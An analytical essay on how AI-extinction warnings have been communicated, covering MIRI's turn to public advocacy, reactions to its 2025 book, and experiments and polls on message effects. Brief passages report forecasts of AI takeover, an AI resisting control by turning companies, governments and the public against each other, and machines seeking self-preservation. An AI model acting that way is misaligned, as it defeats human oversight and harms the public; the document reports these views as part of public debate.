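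Defenders of the old advice worried about how AI researchers would react. Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, expected that trying to slow research through regulation would fail and would make those researchers see people working on safety as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Grace replied that many of them were worried themselves and that none had a moral right to endanger the world. She accepted that they might retaliate, but objected to describing a request for caution as a betrayal. She added that people outside the safety community could make the request if those inside it could not risk doing so. She also guessed, without much evidence, that persuading the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies might be enough, which would not require a mass campaign.

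In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo later defended the movement's technical focus. He thought it unreasonable to treat technical progress as hopeless, because people have often underestimated how fast scientific knowledge grows. He accepted that public advocacy for strong governance could be valuable, but saw particular risks in campaigns to pause AI. Grace said that she was undecided about specific measures but wanted people to stop rejecting the whole category in advance. She quoted Yudkowsky, among others, as fearing that public alarm would alienate the leading laboratories. His own institute turned to public outreach the following year.

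## MIRI's turn to the public from 2023

MIRI had left most outreach to others since 2013, first because Oxford and Cambridge had more prestige and later because its leaders believed they were better at research. In early 2024 Malo Bourgon, who had become chief executive the previous autumn, announced that policy and communication would probably come ahead of research. MIRI now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and it valued communication mainly as a way to bring that about.

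### Why communication overtook research

MIRI's leaders had lost hope in their technical work. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research programme they had started in 2017 had "largely failed", and staff spent much of the next two years looking for a better plan. Meanwhile, the models behind ChatGPT were more capable than some at MIRI had expected. In a poll in autumn 2023, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was nine years until AGI. The leaders thought it very unlikely that anyone would learn to align AGI in time.

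Outsiders were also listening more than MIRI had expected. In February 2023 Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast Bankless, and in March he published an article in TIME titled "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. The article was TIME's most visited page for a week, and the response pleasantly surprised MIRI.

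The article was as unguarded as anything Yudkowsky had written in 2010. It said that governments enforcing the moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Someone who had helped edit the draft and later joined MIRI's staff called that wording a mistake because nobody had anticipated how readers would take it.

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement with hundreds of scientists and public figures. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The 2015 open letter had mentioned only "potential pitfalls". In 2010 a LessWrong member had expected nothing from Congress on the subject, but in December 2023 Bourgon spoke at a forum in the US Senate. The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", their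 estimated probability of catastrophe.

These events show that people were paying attention, but not that MIRI had persuaded them, since a page can attract visitors who think it absurd. According to *Written statement* (Bourgon, 2023), the Senate forum's title included the words "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", so Schumer's question was less remarkable than it sounds. MIRI itself thought that public statements by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had been pivotal. It also admitted that policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, and chose it because every other plan looked worse.

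### The 2024 communications strategy

Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, explained in May 2024 that MIRI now aimed to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) worldwide. Duleba feared that ordinary political bargaining would reduce any law to an ineffective compromise. She thought policymakers would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, "including their children". In the meantime, MIRI asked governments and companies to build an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to stop development if they later decided to.

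MIRI's main audience was now policymakers and their staff, because only governments can enforce a worldwide halt. In 2010 it had put potential researchers first. The advisers policymakers rely on came next, especially people with experience in national security, who are used to thinking about risk. MIRI also needed the general public, because elected officials want to please voters. Duleba still wanted to reach highly technical people, since they made the best advocates and could hold MIRI's arguments to a high standard, but she did not expect to convince most recognised AI experts and did not think it necessary.

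Duleba divided MIRI's output into "rock" content, such as books and websites that stay useful for years, and "wave" content, such as interviews and social media posts that respond to the news. A newcomer might hear about AI risk on a talk show, look up MIRI's website, read a book and then follow MIRI on social media. Someone who sees only a strange remark cannot examine the argument behind it, so MIRI decided to start with rock content. It planned a new website, a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference to go with the book.

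Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic. They wanted MIRI to stay within the Overton window, the range of positions that most people will take seriously in public debate, and to save its credibility instead of spending it on "being weird". She declined for three reasons:

- Many other organisations already took the pragmatic approach, and many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI but published a watered-down message. Few people were speaking candidly.
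- Audiences were numb to ordinary politics and knew when someone was manipulating them.
- A worldwide halt was such a large demand that only "the full unvarnished message" could motivate it. She considered this probably the most important reason.

The point about other organisations justifies having one blunt group among many cautious ones, but not blunt speech from everybody. An admirer of Yudkowsky's video debates had made the same claim about audiences in 2010, and Duleba gave no new evidence for it. Her argument from the size of the demand is stronger, since a person who hears only that AI might cause problems has no reason to support stopping it worldwide. But that argument does not apply to people who want more modest laws. Duleba accepted that in the short term some people might discount MIRI or stop inviting it, but she expected its reputation for straight talking to survive.

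The strategy included one change that the critics of 2010 would have welcomed. MIRI would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous, and it hoped to find and perhaps "invest heavily in" another spokesperson. Duleba explained that Yudkowsky's time, energy and endurance were already limiting what MIRI could do. She did not say that he put people off. Still, multifoliaterose had complained most about claims about Yudkowsky's importance, and MIRI could now make its whole case without mentioning him.

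### Dissent within MIRI and doubts outside it

Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, published her disagreement in a footnote to Bourgon's announcement. She supported a short-term push on policy but thought MIRI's advantage in the longer run was research. She thought there was still a need for technical evidence, preferably from experiments, that could convince government scientists, regulators and decision-makers in AI companies, and that philosophical arguments aimed at the public would do less. She also expected more from influencing the companies and building a consensus among researchers than from regulation in the next one to three years.

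Her advice resembles that of the critics of 2012, but they had wanted proof that Yudkowsky was a good mathematician, while she wanted results about AI systems and safety standards. MIRI partly followed her advice by setting up a technical governance team to study questions such as how to monitor the computing power used for AI. The team's work could make a halt more practical, but it could not supply the experimental evidence of danger that Thiergart wanted.

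The longest-running argument under the announcement was about credibility. Wei Dai, a LessWrong member who had disagreed with MIRI's strategy since 2011, worried that if MIRI told everyone that alignment was extremely hard and researchers then appeared to make progress, MIRI could lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. This could happen whether the progress was real or an illusion that most people could not tell from the real thing.

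Orthonormal, who had recommended Bostrom's institute to cautious donors in 2010, answered that MIRI should say what it believed. Orthonormal added that if MIRI turned out to be wrong about alignment, people should trust it less and trust whichever organisations had been right. This is a good answer if the progress is genuine, but in Wei Dai's other case MIRI would lose its credibility despite being right.

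A reply on MIRI's behalf dealt with that case better. It noted that policymakers could hardly check the claim that a solution was generations away, but could easily confirm that the problem was unsolved, that experts disagreed about how to solve it and that leading figures saw a serious chance of failure. MIRI could base much of its public argument on those facts. But the person replying admitted that they would be much less keen on government intervention if they didn't believe a solution would come too late, so MIRI could not leave that belief out altogether.

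Wei Dai also feared that a mistake by MIRI would discredit everyone else who wanted a pause. This is the spillover that multifoliaterose had described, with the harm falling on other organisations. Wei Dai supported something like a pause but did not share MIRI's confidence, so he had good reason to worry about an ally that claimed to know more. He put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about 50 per cent, and the chance of disaster even if alignment succeeded at 50 per cent too, for a total of about 75 per cent.

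Others doubted that MIRI deserved such confidence. A commenter on MIRI's post about its communications strategy put the risk of extinction below 20 per cent and complained that MIRI relied on analogies and made no predictions that anyone could test before the catastrophe itself. Another said that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving program and had dismissed the neural networks that succeeded. Defenders replied that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it, just as scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 but not the weather in two months. A critic pointed out that climate scientists also make predictions for 2040 and 2070.

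That reply exposes a problem for a blunt campaign. An astronomer who warns of an asteroid can gain credibility by correctly predicting where it will appear next week. MIRI's forecast offers few such near-term tests, so listeners have to judge the argument itself or rely on the reputation of the people who endorse it.

### A slow first year

MIRI's communications team had two members at the start of 2024 and hired three more by late April. One of them, Mitchell Howe, reviewed the year in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*. The new website missed its planned launch dates, and the media asked for fewer interviews than in 2023, when they had wanted more than MIRI could supply. Some staff were disappointed by how little they had published.

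Howe blamed part of the delay on disagreement over what audiences were like. Senior staff knew the many ways clever people close to the field misunderstood MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had experience explaining difficult ideas to mainstream audiences. Each group doubted that the other's drafts would work. Duleba held long conversations with people who knew different amounts about AI, and a colleague tried services for testing messages quickly. MIRI had suggested ten years earlier surveying the people it hoped to influence. At the end of 2024, it still had hypotheses to test.

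A reader of MIRI's end-of-year update complained in the comments that it contained "barely any details" of what the organisation had done. A member of the communications team agreed, said that much of the year had gone on hiring and preparation, and thought it reasonable for donors to wait. MIRI could afford a slow year because it had about $16 million in reserve and expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024. Howe promised that in 2025 the team would err towards publishing on time, even when it was not fully satisfied with the wording.

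### Soares's case for courage

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (June 2025), Soares urged other people to speak as plainly as MIRI did. He argued that listeners notice a speaker's embarrassment. Someone who seems ashamed of thinking that AI could kill everyone invites ridicule, while someone who treats it as an obvious and serious threat is more likely to get a serious answer. He described a dinner with an elected official at which his companions dared to mention only that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

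Soares's main evidence was the response to his forthcoming book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They had asked roughly seven national security professionals for comments. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People only remotely connected to them, such as the former central banker Ben Bernanke, also responded well. Soares thought this showed that people were ready to hear about the danger.

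He also reported the refusals. Few of the celebrities he wrote to replied, and most people working in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. None of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would yet do so in public. The favourable answers therefore came mostly from people who risked little by giving them, and calling a book important is easier than supporting a worldwide halt. Still, five out of seven is a striking result for a book with that title, and it is hard to explain if such claims reliably make intelligent people dismiss the speaker.

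Soares also discussed SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say plainly that AI threatened extinction and to demand regulation "with teeth". The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that a slightly milder bill might have become law, while Soares concluded that the mild approach had failed. He argued that politicians took the bill for an ordinary attempt to regulate an industry, because people who really believed that everyone was going to die would not ask for annual reports.

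He admitted that the veto fitted both explanations. He also cited Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance, who had objected that regulation would hold America back against China or protect established companies. But the remarks he quoted concern regulation in general, and a politician who understood the extinction argument might make the same objections. The drafter later said that the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their idea of what people would say in public, but added that the success of courage in 2025 did not prove it would have worked in 2023.

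Some people who replied accepted the advice about confidence but not MIRI's message. One did not believe that superintelligence would kill everyone, but thought a speaker could be just as courageous in saying that the risk was real and that society should do more about it. On this view, people with moderate beliefs should sound moderate, and Soares's complaint applies only to those who privately share his fears but talk about something else. Soares agreed that courage was about what people said, not their tone, and that a speaker could be both courageous and polite.

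Another respondent, who said he and Soares both got mixed reviews for how they came across, warned against treating a belief as obvious when the audience does not hold it. He said listeners start to wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots and no longer feel free to ask for reasons. He preferred to state his concerns plainly and signal which ones he expected people to find harder to accept. Soares agreed that speakers should consider what the listener already believes. This is close to the older advice on inferential distance and to the wording that Jordan and multifoliaterose worked out in 2010.

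They also discussed the argument that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves attention because the stakes are so high. One participant had found that readers heard this as a trick and disliked the people who used it. Soares said the argument did a lot of damage when the speaker thought the danger was substantial. He claimed that hardly anyone who had studied the question thought the chance was really small, but others named informed sceptics who put it at about 1 per cent.

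### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The book came out on 16 September 2025. It argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, everyone on Earth will die, and it says that this is not exaggeration for effect. Soares (2025), *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, had explained the book's purpose: if public figures simply started talking about the danger, people would no longer feel they had to discuss it "in hushed tones".

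The book sold well, but not well enough to cover the cost of producing and promoting it. It reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, and interviews with the authors received millions of views, according to MIRI (2025). Its endorsers ranged from the actor Whoopi Goldberg to the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, who had Soares on his podcast. The bestseller ranking is weaker evidence of interest among the general public than it seems, because MIRI had asked its supporters to order early. In a newsletter the following March, MIRI (2026) wrote that without their help the book might not have made the list.

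Reviewers disagreed sharply about the book. Collier's *More Was Possible*, a review in Asterisk, calls it more accessible than its authors' earlier writing and "marginally less condescending", but also less coherent, with premises that they do not fully explain. A MIRI employee promoting the book in *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* conceded that some people found Yudkowsky's other writing arrogant and said this book was more measured. A critic and an ally therefore both thought the tone had improved, and the remaining disagreement was about the argument. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attacked the argument on much the same grounds as the commenter who wanted testable predictions. They had an interest in the question, since critics had told them that their own company's work would destroy the world.

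In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander, who had written on LessWrong as Yvain, observed that moderates and MIRI both say what they believe, and that each side also happens to think its own message is better public relations. Moderates want to stay on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested phrases and might act if somebody made the case without hedging. This coincidence is a reason to distrust both sides' judgement of what works, since neither has to choose between honesty and effectiveness.

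Another worry was that readers would remember the book for its most extreme proposal. In the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one participant, apparently the philosopher William MacAskill himself, asked an AI model what readers would take the book to be about. The answer was that they would see it as a "shut-it-all-down-now" manifesto calling for governments to be ready to bomb data centres. This answer isn't evidence from actual readers, but the reaction to the TIME article makes it plausible.

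*MIRI Newsletter 125* reports that several members of Congress told MIRI the book had influenced their thinking, and that Representative Brad Sherman held it up at a hearing. MIRI admitted that it remained to be seen how much of this would turn into action. Its technical governance team also gave sympathetic officials a specific proposal to consider. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out terms that would stop dangerous advances while leaving people free to use today's safe applications.

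MIRI's first fundraiser in six years fell well short of its target, despite the book's place on the bestseller list. The target was $6 million, including $1.6 million in matching money, and the appeal raised just over $1.8 million. Even if the matching money came on top of that, the total was at most $3.4 million. In the discussion of the appeal, donors asked how anyone could measure what the communications work achieved. An employee replied under MIRI's post that people who wanted a clearly defined product should rightly give less to MIRI. MIRI did plan to hire someone in 2026 to measure which messages worked. It also set aside about $3.2 million for outreach that year, five times the Singularity Institute's total spending in 2010.

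### Public warnings in 2026

MIRI also promoted *The AI Doc*, a documentary made by others that featured two MIRI staff and sold around 80,000 tickets in its first ten days. In June 2026 it announced AI StopWatch, a daily news service covering jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) explained that readers who came for those subjects might become more willing to consider the long-term danger. The service revived what Muehlhauser had called indirect outreach in 2014, using news instead of Harry Potter fan fiction.

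Politicians also took up the subject, though not always in the form MIRI wanted. In April Senator Bernie Sanders held an online forum on the "existential threat" of AI and complained that Congress had never seriously discussed it. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had also proposed a US moratorium on building data centres, which fell well short of an international agreement on superintelligence. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reported that this new popular movement was not turning out quite as people in AI safety had hoped.

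Researchers and AI company staff, whose silence Soares had complained about, became much more outspoken. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it masterfully worded because it asked for preparation instead of an immediate halt, avoided words such as "pause" and "shutdown", and did not spell out the full danger. He would have preferred it to be more explicit about existential risk, but thought it said about as much as a letter could without losing signatures.

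The letter thus relied on mild wording, as the 2015 letter had, but asked much more of its signatories. Those who signed in 2015 only had to agree that AI systems should do what people want, whereas the employees who signed in 2026 were telling a government that it might need to slow down their own industry.

In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and gave a public warning. The newsletter *AI 185 Preference Cascade* said that he had turned an existing trend into "an avalanche". In a preference cascade, people who have kept an opinion to themselves hear others voice it, decide it is safe to speak, and encourage more people to do the same. The story from Asilomar, in which a researcher and his professor each hid the same interest, illustrates the situation before a cascade. Soares had hoped the book would start such a cascade.

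Paul Christiano's Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November show how far the change had gone. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI, later headed AI safety at a US government institute, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He spoke on three consecutive nights at Geoffrey Hinton's invitation. Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that he began with what he called the most important sentence, that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant a situation in which AI systems pursued their own goals and neither an ordinary citizen nor Donald Trump could stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

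Multifoliaterose had recommended giving the reasons first and the conclusion last. Christiano gave his conclusion first, but he had three evenings to supply the reasons and a record that made people want to hear them. He put the chance of a takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said there was a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, companies would within a year have a superintelligence able to overthrow the government. He wanted the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they could keep them secure.

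Two outlets reported this as serious news, without the embellishment of the killer-robot headlines of 2015, though the claim was far more alarming. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, wrote in Forbes Australia that both Christiano and Hinton had "chilling messages". Newsweek's report, Gibbs (2026), *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, explained the expert's argument that an AI resisting control could set companies, governments and the public against one another, so that ordinary people would not know whom to blame.

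Speaking plainly about AI risk still drew criticism. After an attack in 2026, a commentator quoted in Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* wrote that people who warn about AI could either play down the risk in the hope of preventing more violence, or speak truthfully and accept that the danger of violence was real. OpenAI's Chris Lehane called some of the public discussion irresponsible. Unlike multifoliaterose's objection, this one concerns listeners who believe the warning too strongly.

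How much MIRI contributed to the change is uncertain. Public talk of extinction did not rise steadily after 2023. Earlier in 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* said that most people had moved on and started using AI to plan birthday parties. When MIRI declared later in the year that "the global conversation on AI has begun", it cited Coxon's resignation, calls for a slowdown by company heads and employees, and a series of incidents in which AI systems had misbehaved. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, by a writer who had come to prefer the moderate view, describes being "distinctly underwhelmed" by the book and feeling the danger only after later events. But the writer had been reading Yudkowsky's warnings since 2022, so already knew an argument that explained those events.

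## Experiments and surveys on what such messages do

Nobody in the 2010 debate could say how many listeners a strange claim attracted and how many it put off. Researchers have since tested parts of the dispute, first with climate scientists as the speakers and later with warnings about AI. Most researchers questioned members of the public online, whereas multifoliaterose had worried mainly about mathematicians and other people who might have joined the work.

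### Whether advocacy costs a scientist credibility

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed American adults a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about his work. IFLScience gives the number of participants as 1,235. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of six versions of the post. According to Eos, the versions ranged from a finding that carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million to calls for particular policies.

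One of the researchers wrote in The Conversation that people found Wilson as credible when he urged action on climate change as when he described new evidence. He did not lose credibility even when he argued for cutting emissions from coal-fired power stations. His credibility fell slightly only when he called for more nuclear power stations.

The team also asked about scientists in general, a partial test of spillover, and found almost no change. But people form their opinion of science over many years, so one post by a stranger is unlikely to shift it. It could more easily shift someone's opinion of a small cause they have only just heard of.

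Wilson also made no claims that were hard to believe, such as predicting the end of the world or naming a successor to save it. The nuclear version comes closest to the 2010 complaint, and it suggests that people react more to what a speaker asks for than to the fact that they ask for something. A companion experiment, *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues), varied both the topic, from flu to marijuana, and how controversial the scientist's solution was. The introduction to a later study, *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026), summarises the two experiments as finding that scientists lose credibility only when they back a very specific or highly controversial policy. A worldwide halt to AI development is both, so this research should be much more reassuring to a scientist who wants more safety research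 than to MIRI.

Participants saw Wilson, an older white man, only through one post, not the interview itself. He also kept out of party politics. The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the results but warned in a commentary, quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), that they were no "green light" for scientists to say anything without thinking about the repercussions.

In January 2025 van Sebille and colleagues ran an experiment with 996 Dutch adults. Half read a neutral text in which a professor described the climate benefits of replacing garden tiles with plants. The others read a version in which he also urged everyone to remove their tiles and said he had removed his own. Readers of the second version found him slightly more credible, mainly because he seemed more sensitive and caring, but they were no more likely to feel called to change their gardens. People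 who worried little about climate change reacted less well to the advocacy than people who worried a lot, even though garden tiles are not a contentious topic.

Scientists seem to lose more credibility when they take sides in party politics. In another experiment, 3,700 Americans and 135 journalists rated profiles of invented academics who had posted political opinions online. They found the neutral academics most credible, and the stronger the posts on either side, the less they trusted the academic's research or wanted to read it.

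### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics of extinction warnings often say the warnings distract people from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Other groups read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the tone the same.

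The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently change how people rated present harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than extinction.

One result did support the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment was larger and would probably have detected a drop of that size, but it found none.

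Legislatures have limited time and must choose which risks to address, while survey respondents can worry about all of them at once. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly notes that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction changes what institutions fund or regulate.

The results also bear on multifoliaterose's claim that unbelievable statements repel people on average. Participants took the idea that AI might destroy humanity more seriously after reading about it. However, the headlines were in the voice of a respected newspaper, so readers had no individual speaker to suspect of seeking status. An average can also rise while a minority is repelled, and the 2010 dispute was partly about who was in that minority.

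### Before and after a video or a talk

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise public awareness of existential risks, tested articles and videos on American and Dutch participants. It asked them to list the three events they thought most likely to "cause human extinction within the next 100 years", showed them one item and then asked again. An answer counted as awareness of AI risk if it mentioned AI, robots or computers, but not if it mentioned only technology. In a follow-up study, the Observatory also asked participants to rate their concern from 0 to 10.

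A participant who adds AI to the second list has not necessarily been persuaded of the risk, since someone who had just watched a film about asteroids would probably add asteroids. The design has no control group that watches something else, and participants can easily guess what the researchers hope to see. It can show that people understood a video, but not that they will still worry about AI a month later.

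These studies offer a rough comparison of speakers. A reader of the results pointed out that a CNBC article mostly about Stephen Hawking had unremarkable effects, while a CNN video that was largely an interview with James Barrat, a much less famous author, did well. This suggests that fame was not the deciding factor, but the difference may be due to format rather than speaker, since one item was an article and the other a video.

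The Existential Risk Observatory's list question is more useful when respondents have not just watched anything. In response to it, 24 per cent of Americans named AI unprompted, and the Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a later rise of ten points. With about 300 respondents, each figure could be off by about five points either way.

Noah Wilson found that after three minutes of material on catastrophic risks from AI, 79 per cent of respondents said they were more concerned and 80 per cent more supportive of federal regulation. He relied on respondents' own accounts of how their opinions had changed, and people who want to be helpful tend to say that a presentation worked.

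A more detailed study took place at Harvard on 11 March 2026, when Soares spoke for 13 minutes about his 2025 book with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compare the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded, respondents gave an average probability of 50.5 per cent before the event and 56.9 per cent after it.

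| How much people said they already knew | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 |

The newcomers moved most, and none of them moved in the direction that multifoliaterose would have feared. However, they had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The audience's initial median estimate was around 50 per cent, while AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey, and they may well include anyone the talk annoyed. The speaker was also one of the study's two authors.

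Arguments about AI risk may have a different effect when people also see counterarguments. AI Impacts tested such arguments on about 570 people, according to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary. People who also saw counterarguments lowered their estimates of the risk more often than they raised them. Without counterarguments, the estimates rose by an average of only 1.3 per cent. The answers also depended on whether people used a slider or a text box, so small shifts in such surveys deserve little weight.

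### Worry without priority

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, to find out which would make Americans sign a petition or contact a representative. In each of 15 questions, the 1,063 participants picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did well. Existential risk ranked last overall, although 18- to 24-year-olds placed it fourth.

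The researchers believe that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage more with dangers close to their own lives. Their test cannot confirm any of these explanations, because it measured only which messages people preferred. Participants had to call some messages the least compelling even if all 18 moved them to act. Each theme had only three messages, so one clumsy sentence could lower a theme's score a lot. The mental health theme scored badly mainly because of a line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

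Polls support the more general point that extinction is not a priority for most people. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. Only 6 per cent of all voters listed AI as one of their two top issues. Since 25 per cent of voters expected extinction and did not list AI, only about 2 per cent did both. So roughly one in 13 of those who expected extinction listed AI, hardly more than the share among all voters. If these answers are sincere, convincing somebody that AI will probably kill everyone does almost nothing to change how they vote. However, some respondents may have ticked "likely" without much thought.

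How much worry polls find depends on the question. YouGov asks Americans how concerned they are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In 2023, 46 per cent of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. MarketingProfs reports that the figure had fallen to 36 per cent by late 2024. In August 2025, YouGov instead asked people to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, and nuclear war came first with 55 per cent, according to the toplines in its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

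Concern has since risen again, but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, found 61 per cent of liberals concerned, up from 42 per cent in 2023, while conservatives had stayed almost level at 44 per cent. These figures don't show what caused the change. But if people come to see warning about AI as a liberal activity, scientists who do it may start to face the penalty for partisanship found in the experiment with invented academics.

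Other polls that month used broader wording and got higher numbers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86 per cent favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. Headlines can make such answers sound stronger than they are. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported fear, whereas The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds in the same survey saw a moderate risk. MIRI has more persuading to do on policy, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

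### The cost of attention

A 2025 attempt to create a GiveWell for AI safety compared YouTube channels by how much attention they bought per dollar. It multiplied the minutes people spent watching by three weights: how valuable the audience was, how well the video conveyed its message, and how closely that message matched what the evaluator wanted people to hear. It then divided the result by the cost, including the presenters' unpaid time.

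Good channels achieved the equivalent of 150 to 300 minutes of viewing per dollar. By comparison, a dollar buys about eight unweighted minutes through YouTube advertising, and would buy about ten if spent paying people the average global income to watch.

The result depends heavily on assumptions, though. Where creators supplied no data, the evaluator assumed that viewers watched a third of each video, but one creator said that the average for his most popular podcasts was 12 per cent. He also objected to his channel's score of 18 minutes per dollar, and calculated 389 minutes per dollar after correcting the viewing time and leaving out weeks he had worked before receiving a grant. The evaluator insisted on counting those unpaid weeks.

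The weight for the audience matters even more, because it can plausibly range from 0.1 to 100. The evaluator gave viewers of Robert Miles, an early presenter of videos on AI safety, three times the weight of viewers of Rational Animations, an animated channel. The evaluator had asked about 50 people to name presenters, and all of them mentioned Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. This kind of effect mattered most in the 2010 debate, but the method, like MIRI's outreach figures for 2013, does not count people who decided that the subject was silly.

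### Experts and potential recruits

The closest match to multifoliaterose's mathematics students is a group of 111 machine learning experts, most of them academics, whom Severin Field surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field gave each expert one of four short readings at random: a summary by Stuart Russell of the fears about AI alignment, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, an older warning by Bill Joy that dealt mainly with other technologies, or, for comparison, a WIRED article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction.

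The experts rated nine statements before and after reading, including the claim that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. Their concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance, and the readings had similar effects. The experts found Russell's reading the most convincing. One complained that Aschenbrenner's extrapolations resembled the thinking in Ray Kurzweil's books, which suggests that the old association with the Singularity still puts some experts off.

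The alarming text did not measurably repel experts or win them over, which is weak evidence against both sides of the 2010 debate. Only 87 people reached the final part, about 22 for each reading, so the survey could have detected only large differences. About 90 per cent of the people Field emailed did not take part, and researchers who thought the subject ridiculous had little reason to.

Field also found that 63 per cent of the experts knew little or nothing of instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. Those who knew more about it were slightly less likely to think people overstate the risks. He suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, which would fit Yudkowsky's account of inferential distance. The correlation could also arise because people who are already worried have more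 reason to read about the subject.

None of these studies measured whether anyone became a researcher or a donor. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) uses a model to estimate how many years of research a prize and two conference events might produce, but it does not follow the participants. The experiments also did not compare a speaker who puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent with one who says it is nearly certain, although that difference is much of what divides MIRI from its more moderate allies.

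An experiment could settle this, but it would have to be large. Researchers would give one random group of students a guarded statement and another a blunt one, then find out years later who had worked on AI risk or donated. If the blunt statement cut a student's chance of doing either from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, the researchers would need about 770 students in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would need about 4,700 per group if the drop were from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent.
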